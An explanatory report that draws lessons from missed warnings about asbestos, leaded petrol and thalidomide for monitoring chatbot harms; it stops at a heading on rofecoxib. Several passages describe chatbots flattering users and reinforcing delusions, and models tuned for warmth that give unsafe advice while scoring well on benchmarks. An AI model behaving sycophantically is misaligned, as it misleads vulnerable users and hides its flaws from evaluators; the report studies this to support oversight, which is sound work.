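# Missed early warnings in past hazards and what monitoring of conversational AI should track

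## What is an early warning signal, and what can past hazards teach about chatbots?

An early warning signal is an observation that gives reason to suspect a harm before anyone has established that the harm is real. People saw such signals for asbestos, leaded petrol and many medicines, but years or decades often passed before a government or manufacturer acted.

People are now raising similar warnings about conversational AI, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems. They noted press accounts of psychosis and suicide among people who had been using chatbots, but found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The accounts are therefore signals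 at most, and the history of asbestos does not make them stronger evidence. The older cases can supply measures, such as how long it took anyone to believe the first person who noticed the hazard, and a record of the errors that lengthened the delay.

### Hazard, risk and signal

A hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. On the European Food Safety Authority's page *Hazard vs. Risk*, a shark in the sea is the hazard and swimming with it is the risk. When nobody swims, the shark is still a hazard but poses no risk.

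Safety engineers used to use the word hazard only for threats to physical health and the environment. They increasingly include some psychological harm, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their AI systems are safe. The wider meaning is necessary for chatbots because a conversation cannot directly cause physical injury. A chatbot that endorses false beliefs is a hazard in this sense. The risk depends on how many users bring such beliefs to it, how long they talk, and what they do next.

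The most detailed definition of a signal comes from pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on sale. A legal text on Europe's database of suspected drug reactions, *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link, likely enough "to justify verificatory action". A signal therefore needs more support than a rumour but far less than proof.

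A reported event may have nothing to do with the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* points out that the patient's illness or another medicine could be the cause. The agency's safety committee looks into the signal and may then decide that nothing more is needed, ask the manufacturer for a study, change the leaflet, or restrict the drug urgently. It is normal for a proper check to find no problem, and this shouldn't embarrass whoever raised the signal.

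Suppose a psychiatrist admits a patient who has spent three weeks discussing a conspiracy with a chatbot. The chatbot may have fed the delusion, or the illness may have come first, with the long conversations as a symptom. The psychiatrist would see the same thing in either case, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use.

Counting more patients doesn't show whether chatbots cause psychiatric crises, because some of those people would have been ill anyway. According to the platform's own data, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with psychosis, mania or a similar acute crisis. Unlike most collections of case reports, this figure has a denominator, the number of people exposed. But interpreting it also requires the base rate, meaning how common such crises are in a comparable population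 that doesn't use chatbots.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A smoke alarm goes off at breakfast. The family leaves the house and calls the fire brigade, who find burnt toast. This is a false alarm, a warning that led to action against a harm later shown not to exist. A month later the alarm sounds again and everyone assumes it is toast, but a cable is smouldering behind the fridge. This is a missed hazard, a real harm that nobody acted on in time. Statisticians call a false alarm a false positive and a missed hazard a false negative.

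The alarm worked on both mornings. In most of the hazard histories, too, somebody gave a warning and others did not act on it, which is a different failure from having no detector.

A household that burns toast every week and has one fire in fifty years hears about 2,600 toast alarms for each real one, so the family's guess that "it's only toast" was very likely to be right. Acting on that guess was still a bad decision, because looking behind the fridge takes a minute and a fire can destroy the house. A less sensitive alarm would go off less often for toast, but it would also wake them later on the night of a fire.

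Discounting a signal means giving it less weight than the evidence behind it deserves. The toast example shows why this is hard to demonstrate: someone who ignored a warning that later came true may have judged the odds correctly. The question is then whether they also considered how much harm a mistake would do.

### Where the histories come from

Much of the material on missed hazards comes from two books by an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information. The first, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), has fourteen case studies, among them X-rays, asbestos, benzene and the collapse of fisheries. The editors put four questions to every author:

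- When did the first credible scientific warning appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about the risk, and when?
- What did that cost or save, and for whom?
- What could help people who face such decisions in future?

The editors picked authors who had taken part in the events, as the European Environment Agency openly acknowledged. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the gases that thin the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante had done the first cohort study of workers exposed to benzene and then spent years in the US government trying to reduce their exposure. These people knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but they had also been on one side of the argument.

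All fourteen cases are missed hazards, although the editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some. Some people recommended an American book of about 25 supposedly unfounded health scares, but they did not take up the editors' offer to print the strongest half dozen.

The European Environment Agency produced a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), partly to fill that gap, and it includes a chapter on alleged false alarms. It also adds leaded petrol, mercury and DDT, and its case studies were peer reviewed. Seven questions structured the work. Slides from a conference call that April, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE), give a version with five questions. One of these, missing from the 2001 list, is where the knowledge behind the first warning came from and what arguments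 people made with it. The two volumes contain 34 case studies, but not all of them should be counted as missed hazards, because the second volume includes mobile phones and nanotechnology, where the harm was still in dispute.

The European Environment Agency found that in most of the fourteen earlier cases, misplaced certainty that there was no harm helped to delay prevention. This certainty confused "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm", which CHE's slides note are usually different. Often nobody had done the relevant research, or the methods of the day could not have found the effect.

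The other body of evidence is the record of medicines withdrawn from sale. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of adverse reactions. The median time from the earliest published report of the reaction to the drug's first withdrawal was six years. In 330 of the 462 cases, case reports were the best evidence available before the drug was withdrawn, so regulators and manufacturers often acted on signals without waiting for proof.

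### Four dates and two lags

We can compare a mineral with a medicine or a chatbot by using the same four dates for each. The table gives these dates for cholera in Victorian London, which the European Environment Agency presents as an early success for precaution.

| Date | What counts | Cholera in London |
|---|---|---|
| First documented signal | The earliest written observation that gave reason to suspect the harm | 1849: the physician John Snow publishes a pamphlet linking cholera to dirty water |
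| First systematic study | The first organised comparison or count of cases | 1854: Snow compares districts that drink from a clean and a polluted supply |
| Official acceptance | A responsible public body agrees that the harm and its cause are real | 1884, as a stand-in: Robert Koch announces the discovery of the cholera bacterium |
| First effective action | The first measure that reduced the harm | 1854: the authorities take the handle off the Broad Street pump |

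Two subtractions follow:

Recognition lag = year of official acceptance − year of first documented signal

Action lag = year of first effective action − year of first documented signal

For cholera, the recognition lag was 35 years (1849 to 1884) and the action lag was five (1849 to 1854), so action came three decades before acceptance. The Royal College of Physicians had already called Snow's theory "untenable" when he recommended removing the pump handle on 7 September 1854, and the General Board of Health rejected the theory that same year because most experts blamed bad air. The handle came off the next day anyway. Removing it would have done little harm if Snow had been wrong, since some Londoners would only have had to walk further for water.

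Each of these dates involves a judgement. Koch's discovery is a scientific event, and an official body could have accepted Snow's view well before it, which would shorten the recognition lag. The outbreak was already declining when the pump handle was removed, so the removal helped but did not end the epidemic alone, and it protected only one neighbourhood.

For medicines, the six-year median may overstate the action lag, because withdrawal is the last resort and a warning on the label may have reduced the harm years before. But the median may also understate the lag for patients in some countries. Onakpoya and colleagues measured the time until the first country withdrew a drug, and 179 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn in one country only.

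Neither formula uses the date of the first systematic study. The date is still useful because it shows how much of the wait passed before anybody looked, and how much passed after somebody had looked but others were not persuaded.

### What kind of harm a chatbot could do

Pathologists can examine the bodies of people killed by cholera or asbestos, but if chatbots do harm, much of it will be in what people feel and believe.

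A psychological effect is a change in mood, attachment or mental health. One example is emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships, duties or sources of support, as when a man talks to a companion app every evening and lets his friendships lapse. Another is what has become known as a delusional spiral. A woman begins to suspect that her neighbours are spying on her, and her chatbot agrees and supplies reasons. She comes back with new observations, and over some weeks the belief grows through these exchanges. As far as anyone knows, neither person is a typical user. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed link heavy use of companion apps to more loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve it.

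An epistemic effect is a change in what a person believes, how confidently they believe it, or how well they check and reason. In one study in the same review, people wrote a text with a chatbot's help, and their own opinions moved towards the ones the model had suggested. In another, a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The two kinds of effect overlap, as in the woman's delusion, which is both an illness and a false belief.

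Sycophancy could contribute to either kind. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that compromise accuracy or the user's interests. A reader can spot it in a transcript, but the transcript does not show what happened to the user afterwards. Sycophancy is therefore a behavioural risk factor, an observable kind of response that may raise the chance of harm but does not show that harm occurred. A single transcript can also understate the risk. The woman's conversation might look harmless on any one evening, and only its trajectory, the course of her conversations over many days, would give cause for worry.

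### Limits of the comparison

The hazard histories mostly cover cases that ended badly, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 products drew a warning and 20 of them proved harmful. A book about those 20 would show a warning before every disaster, so a reader might conclude that warnings are reliable, even though nine in ten were wrong. To assess a new warning, a regulator needs the probability of harm given a warning, but the book gives the probability of a warning given harm. Calculating the probability the regulator needs requires also counting the 180 products that turned out fine.

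The withdrawal records have the opposite bias, because they include only drugs that somebody acted on and omit harmful drugs that stayed on the market. Some of the withdrawn drugs may even have been harmless. For certain withdrawals after reported deaths, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) found no clear demonstration that the drug was the cause, and experts still argue over whether it should have been withdrawn.

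Hindsight is another problem, because a researcher who knows the outcome can search the archives for the earliest remark that fits, and that remark will look far clearer than it did among the others made that year. Always choosing the earliest report also makes the lag as long as possible. The European Environment Agency asked for conclusions in "the spirit of the times", which is the right standard but hard to meet for authors who had taken part in the dispute themselves. Even the starting date can be disputed. The agency dates the warning on ozone-destroying gases to 1974 but concedes that some people would put the first clues earlier.

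The cases also differ from one another. The European Environment Agency concluded in 2013 that each has its own features, from the type of innovation to the culture of the period. Cholera causes illness within hours of exposure, while asbestos takes decades. Nobody knows yet how long an effect of chatbots would take to appear.

The largest difference from past hazards is that a chatbot changes. Asbestos was the same mineral when a British factory inspector described it in 1898 as when the UK government decided to ban it in 1998, so a century of evidence could accumulate about it. A company can retrain a chatbot in weeks, and small changes matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well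 on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models. Tests before release can miss a change like that, which is a reason for post-deployment monitoring, or measuring a system's behaviour and effects after its public release.

A study that finds no harm from this year's model may be weak evidence about next year's. Updates can also help, because a company that takes a signal seriously can change its product for every user at once, whereas asbestos manufacturers could not change the insulation already in people's walls. A report of harm needs to include the date and model version. Without them, nobody can tell which chatbot the first documented signal was about, or whether a later update made any difference.

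## Who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, and what happened to the warnings?

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn and can be spun into cloth. Commercial mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years there were over 100 asbestos products. People who work with asbestos breathe in the fibres, which scar the lungs (asbestosis). The fibres can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that normally kills within a year.

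### Asbestos: the first warnings

The earliest known warning about asbestos came from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. The inspectors' report for 1898 listed asbestos among four dusty trades that were damaging workers' lungs. Deane added that a medical inspector had seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles under the microscope. She wrote that where these particles hung in the air of a room, the effects were "injurious, as might have been expected". She also foresaw the common objection that some long-serving workers were perfectly healthy. Every unhealthy trade has such survivors, and only death statistics could settle the question, but she thought the inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them.

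A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at a London hospital, saw a 33-year-old man with scarred lungs. The man had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory, where machines comb out the fibres. He said that ten people had been working there when he joined and that all the others had died at about thirty.

Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he had only the man's word for it. According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's first volume, nobody checked. Someone would have had to get nine names from one factory and find out what had happened to those people. Murray also told the inquiry he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry did not add asbestos to its list of causes of industrial disease.

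That same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and included designs for equipment to catch the dust. The report too had little effect. In Britain the Factory Department surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and saw no serious hazard. It then commissioned experiments in which animals that breathed asbestos developed mild scarring, but in 1917 it looked again, found no new evidence and did nothing more. By 1918, Gee and Greenberg write, some North American insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers, although *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* puts the refusals slightly later. An insurer can refuse a customer on suspicion, which is usually not enough for a regulator to act against a factory.

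In *Too little, too late?*, the historian Bartrip (1998) argues that these warnings were not very prominent at the time. The inspectors' remarks on asbestos in 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page report, and an 891-page book on dangerous trades mentioned asbestos only once, in 1902. He thinks later writers have collected a few scattered remarks and made them look like knowledge. He is right that nobody in 1906 could have known how many people asbestos would kill. But a warning can justify a check without establishing the death toll, and the one about the carding room was a specific claim about a specific place.

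### The study of 363 workers

In 1924 Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale, died of what her doctor called asbestos poisoning. He said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. A pathologist, William Cooke, published her case, and other doctors began to report similar cases. In February 1928 a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker whose lung scarring had no likely cause other than asbestos, and the Factory Department sent its medical inspector, Edward Merewether, to find out whether his case was an exception.

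Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, gave the results for 363 workers. Ninety-five of them, or 26%, had scarred lungs. None of the 89 people with under five years in the industry had the disease, but 17 of the 21 with twenty years or more did. (Gee and Greenberg give 66% for this last group, which doesn't match the original table's 81%.)

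Merewether had deliberately chosen long-serving workers, which raised the 26% figure. When he corrected for this, the rate fell to just under one in eight. But he had examined almost nobody who wasn't at work that day, which lowered the rate by missing people who had already left because they couldn't breathe. Deane had described this problem thirty years earlier.

### The 1931 rules and the cancers

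Regulations came into force in March 1932, two years after the report. They required employers to extract the dust or supply breathing apparatus. As Bartrip points out, this was quick, and both manufacturers and trade unions accepted the text.

However, the rules were weaker than the evidence warranted. Merewether had found that spinners, who worked in relatively little dust, still developed the disease, though more slowly. He advised reducing dust below the level those spinners had breathed. Manufacturers outnumbered inspectors three to two on the committee that worked out the details. The committee instead took one kind of spinning under good conditions as its benchmark and asked for controls only where the air was dustier. The regulations also left out work on board ships, where men handled asbestos insulation. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to two critics, Bartrip accepts that in hindsight the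 rules covered too few processes and people and set too weak a standard for dust.

Enforcement is more disputed. Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Bartrip replies that inspectors were satisfied with the firms, and that recorded asbestosis deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957 while asbestos imports grew by more than 600%. That comparison is flawed because asbestosis usually takes a decade or more to develop. The deaths in 1957 mostly resulted from exposure when the industry was smaller, not from that year's imports.

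The rules were meant to prevent scarring, but asbestos was also causing cancer. In 1932 a freelance investigator, Ronald Tage, told the Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients from a London firm who also had cancer. More reports followed, and in 1943 Germany began compensating workers who had both asbestosis and lung cancer. British doctors were less sure. Cureton (1948), in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung*, noted that reviewers still disagreed because there were so few asbestos workers and published autopsies. By the 1940s, however, the leading firms knew of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers, according to Tweedale and Hansen in *Protecting the workers*.

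In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers. He followed 113 men with at least twenty years' exposure. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with the 0.8 expected from the death rate for all men. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* treats this result as a rediscovery of what German doctors already knew. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955. The British government took about thirty more years to compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

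The link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, was a worse surprise. Sleggs, a doctor in South Africa's mining region, noticed several cases and sent some to Wagner, a pathologist. The two men toured the mines and asked families and colleagues about each patient's life. Of 47 patients, 45 had been near asbestos, some of them only as children playing on waste dumps. Wagner and his colleagues published these findings in 1960. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about forty years to appear.

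In the United States, the physician Irving Selikoff found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused to show him its records, so he used a trade union's, which led him to insulation workers, who installed asbestos rather than manufacturing it. They were in greater danger than the factory workers, and most earlier research had ignored them. Of 392 with twenty or more years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal.

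By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain tightened its rules in 1969 and several times in the 1980s, partly in response to a television documentary about a 47-year-old woman dying after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. A complete ban took effect in 1999. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

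### The latency lacuna

In his 1955 paper, Doll wrote that asbestosis and the lung cancer that went with it were declining as fewer men had long exposure to the conditions before the 1931 rules. He may have been right about the decline, but it was too early to know how much risk remained under the new rules. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a person's first exposure, and men who started work under those rules had done so at most 23 years earlier.

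Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Latency is the time between exposure and disease, and a lacuna is a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease takes 25 years to appear and a factory halves its dust every ten years. In year 25, researchers can finally measure the harm done by the original dust, but the air now holds only a quarter as much. The manager can truthfully say that no study has linked the current level to any illness, though nobody has shown that it is safe. The same is true in year 50, when researchers can measure the harm done by the dust of year 25 but the level has fallen to one thirty-second of the original.

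Murray's remark to the 1906 inquiry was an early example. Another was in 1964, when researchers presented a follow-up of the workers Doll had studied as support for the view that the work's special dangers had possibly been "completely eliminated". Selikoff saw no such fall in risk among insulation workers, whose excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

Merewether expected lower dust levels first to delay disability among workers and only later to make the disease almost disappear. A drop in cases soon after a clean-up could therefore mean that people are falling ill later, which looks the same in the statistics as prevention.

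Improved conditions are still a reason to expect less harm, but not to assume there will be none. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports that the average number of asbestos fibres in British lungs fell from about 62 per milligram in men born in the early 1940s to 0.5 in men born in the late 1980s. If risk is roughly proportional to dose, a quarter of the dust carries about a quarter of the risk, which is a better working assumption than zero until the evidence arrives. Gee and Greenberg go further and would presume that current exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe, though they admit that society would then sometimes pay to restrict something harmless.

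The gap doesn't require a forty-year disease. It opens whenever a product changes faster than its effects appear, as frequently retrained chatbots may.

### Leaded petrol: a day in Washington

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how the companies sold the additive as "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising. Midgley had also promoted alcohol as an anti-knock fuel, but it would probably have been much less profitable.

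The first warning that leaded petrol could endanger the public came in October 1922. Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley answered that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

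Two years later, five workers at a New Jersey plant died within a week after breathing the compound, some of them hallucinating, and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. At a conference in Washington in May 1925, industry representatives argued that the deaths were weak evidence of danger to ordinary drivers, because the workers had handled the additive in concentrated form. This was a fair argument, but it did not show that drivers were safe.

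Opponents of leaded petrol worried about slow poisoning. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that an inspector can control a factory, but asked, "how can you control the whole country?" Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if there were going to be any. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. His argument also didn't answer Henderson's, because a poison that builds up over many years would look harmless after two.

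The meeting lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory hands. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided the government regulated the product. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but the Public Health Service never continued it. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

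### Robert Kehoe's control groups

Most of this research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory in Cincinnati started with a gift of $130,000 from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men doing other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in the bodies of both groups and concluded that it was naturally present in everyone and therefore couldn't be doing much damage.

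But the men in the comparison group were breathing the same factory air, as critics had pointed out in 1925. Kehoe eventually looked for less exposed subjects in a farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers' food, utensils and excreta also contained lead, and he took this as confirmation, though he had shown only that lead was common.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe's view from outside the field after repeatedly finding lead contamination in his samples. He measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, and in 1965 he reported that people carried far more of it than their ancestors had before industry, so the level Kehoe called "normal" was typical but not natural. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl,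 he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

### The end of sales

Leaded petrol began to decline after General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to meet a new clean air law, because lead ruins the platinum inside them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead, and issued one in 1973. The lead companies sued and at first won, but an appeal court upheld the rule in 1976, reasoning that action under the law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

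Over the next four years, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average person's blood lead fell by 37%. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995, and nearly every country had done so by 2013.

Herbert Needleman published his best-known study in 1979, when the phase-out had already begun. He wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had never been ill from it. Because lead stays in bones and teeth, he collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead in them with the children's intelligence and behaviour. Children with more lead did worse, and he put the average loss at five IQ points. Industry called this small and insignificant. According to Needleman and Gee, its later attacks on him amounted to character assassination, though Needleman is describing his own treatment there. Henderson had suffered earlier, when the US Bureau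 of Mines ended his contract after he refused to join a study that General Motors was paying for.

### Why five points are hard to see

A girl who scores 97 on an IQ test might have scored 102 without exposure to lead from petrol, but nobody can measure what her score would have been. Her parents and doctor see a child within the ordinary range. Her score may also differ from her brother's by more than five points for reasons unrelated to petrol.

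The loss is easiest to see at the extremes of the IQ range. Test designers scale IQ scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. In a million children, about 23,000 will score below 70, the level often associated with intellectual disability, and another 23,000 above 130. If every child loses five points, the group below 70 grows to about 48,000 and the group above 130 shrinks to about 10,000. Needleman and Gee likewise report that the lower group roughly doubles and the upper group roughly halves.

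To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference as statistically significant, a researcher needs about 140 children with high exposure and 140 with low exposure. If the "low" group has also been exposed, as Kehoe's controls were, and has already lost four of the five points, the remaining difference is one point and the researcher needs about 3,500 children in each group. This was a practical problem in the late 1970s, when 78% of young American children had blood lead at or above 10 micrograms per decilitre, a level later research linked to harm, so almost no children could serve as an unexposed comparison group.

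A serious objection to studies like Needleman's was that children with more lead in their bodies might live in poorer homes, and poverty alone could lower their scores. Advisers to Britain's Medical Research Council accepted in 1988 that the studies were consistent with a small negative effect, but said they couldn't conclude that lead was definitely harmful at the levels then found in cities. A later analysis that combined seven long-term studies strengthened the case, linking a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of about six IQ points.

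Chatbots' effects on how people form beliefs could be just as hard to see. If chatbots made several hundred million people slightly worse at checking facts, no single transcript would show it, and researchers would struggle to find people who had never used a chatbot for comparison.

### The four dates

The asbestos dates below are for Britain and the leaded petrol dates are for the United States. Several are debatable. In 1930, officials accepted only that asbestos scarred the lungs. Recognition of the link to lung cancer took about 53 years, from Tage's report in 1932 to compensation in about 1985. Factory inspectors had been pressing for better ventilation since about 1911, which may have prevented some disease before the rules did. The table leaves out New York's ban on leaded petrol and Ethyl's suspension of sales, both in the 1920s, because neither lasted.

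| | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded petrol (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| First documented signal | 1898: Deane's report | 1922: Clark's letter to the Public Health Service |
| First systematic study | 1928–29: Merewether examines 363 workers | 1925: the committee's seven-month study of 252 people |
| Official acceptance | 1930: the Factory Department's report goes to Parliament | 1977: the EPA accepts that lead can damage the brain without obvious symptoms |
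| First effective action | 1932: dust rules come into force | 1976: an appeal court upholds limits on lead in petrol |
| Recognition lag | 32 years | 55 years |
| Action lag | 34 years | 54 years |
| End of legal sales | 1999, after 101 years | 1995, after 73 years |

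## How long did harmful medicines stay on sale after the first reports?

Britain banned asbestos 101 years after the first documented warning. Harmful medicines usually come off the market much sooner, but delays of several years are common and can happen for different reasons. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused a rare and shocking injury, and doctors struggled to connect it with the drug. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, which are so common that no doctor would have noticed a few more. The year after the drug was approved, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking a comparison drug. The researchers suggested that the comparison drug had been preventing heart attacks, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years.

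### Thalidomide and nerve damage

The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan and advertised it as harmless. Mice had survived enormous doses, but according to *The History of Thalidomide*, they had absorbed very little of the drug, and the company had never measured how much reached their blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and was shocked to find it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just started selling a similar syrup for children. Nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals before people took it.

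From April 1959, pharmacists and doctors told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with giddiness, tingling and abnormally cold hands and feet. That October, a neurologist named Voss told the company about three patients with nerve damage after a year on the drug. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients, and company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear.

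The first published report came from Scotland. Leslie Florence, a doctor who took thalidomide, noticed symptoms in himself and some of his patients. He contacted the manufacturer, which told him the drug could not have caused them, according to Med-Chi's short biography, *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence*. His letter about four patients appeared in the *British Medical Journal* on 31 December 1960, 20 months after the first complaints reached Grünenthal. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal had to take steps to make the drug prescription-only.

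### Thalidomide and birth defects

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. He found no similar case in records dating back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. In September 1960 two doctors presented a pair of severely malformed babies, born on consecutive days in the same small town. By 1961 Germany clearly had an epidemic, but nobody knew the cause.

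William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar limb defects in five weeks in May and June 1961. His hospital had 4,000 births a year, and he had never seen a case there. The only drug in all three mothers' notes was thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to pass on his concern, but the company in London did not hear of it until 21 November. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor did not think the evidence justified the expense.

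In Hamburg the paediatrician Widukind Lenz was interviewing affected families, many of whom did not mention Contergan. Then one father said he suspected it because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that the popular press had by then reported the nerve damage, so publicity about one harm helped to expose a worse one. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, which offered to send representatives within a few days. He thought the matter too serious to wait and sent a registered letter on 16 November 1961. Two days later he told a conference that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken the drug in early pregnancy, a figure from Sydney University Press's history of the epidemic.

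By early December the companies had stopped selling thalidomide in Germany and Britain. About 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide by the time the drug came off the market in these and other countries, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

As with the Broad Street pump, action came before the experts agreed on the cause. Thalidomide had already been withdrawn when Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still had doubts in April 1962. Some women who took the drug had healthy babies, and some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it. Researchers later found that thalidomide caused harm only during a short period of early pregnancy, and that some products contained it without naming it. Warkany said the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal.

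Thalidomide stayed on sale for about five months after McBride's warning about birth defects. Sales were restricted about two years after the first complaints of nerve damage.

### Frances Kelsey and the American application

The United States avoided almost all of the harm from thalidomide. The drug company Merrell applied to sell the sleeping pill there in September 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Approval was automatic after 60 days unless the agency objected.

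In an account she later gave the FDA, Kelsey recalled that all three reviewers objected. The chemist could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey herself thought that many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers again found it inadequate.

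Early in 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter. She reasoned that if a few months' use could damage an adult's nerves, nobody knew what up to nine months' exposure would do to a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and declined to do another study, but it agreed to put a warning on the label. It also pressed her for a decision before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

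Kelsey objected that nobody had shown thalidomide to be safe. The limb defects reported in Germany surprised her. Her objection was enough to keep a new drug off the market, whereas withdrawing an approval, she said, was "quite a tedious procedure". In countries where thalidomide was already on sale, sales continued despite the same lack of evidence.

Canada licensed thalidomide in April 1961 and did not withdraw it until March 1962, over three months after Germany and Britain. *The revival of thalidomide* (2011) reports about 115 cases of birth defects from the drug in Canada. The FDA found 17 in the much larger United States, and about half of those mothers had obtained the drug abroad. The others were exposed because Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials. The FDA believed that only thirty or forty doctors had received it.

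The shortage of American cases misled one of the German investigators. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had details of 20 affected babies, and Contergan appeared in five of the histories. He dropped the idea that the drug was the cause because he believed that Americans used it widely without having such babies. In fact it was not on sale in the United States, though Grünenthal had given the impression that it was. Weicker also wrote to American hospitals. The only centre to report an increase was in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, and he discounted those cases too.

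### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

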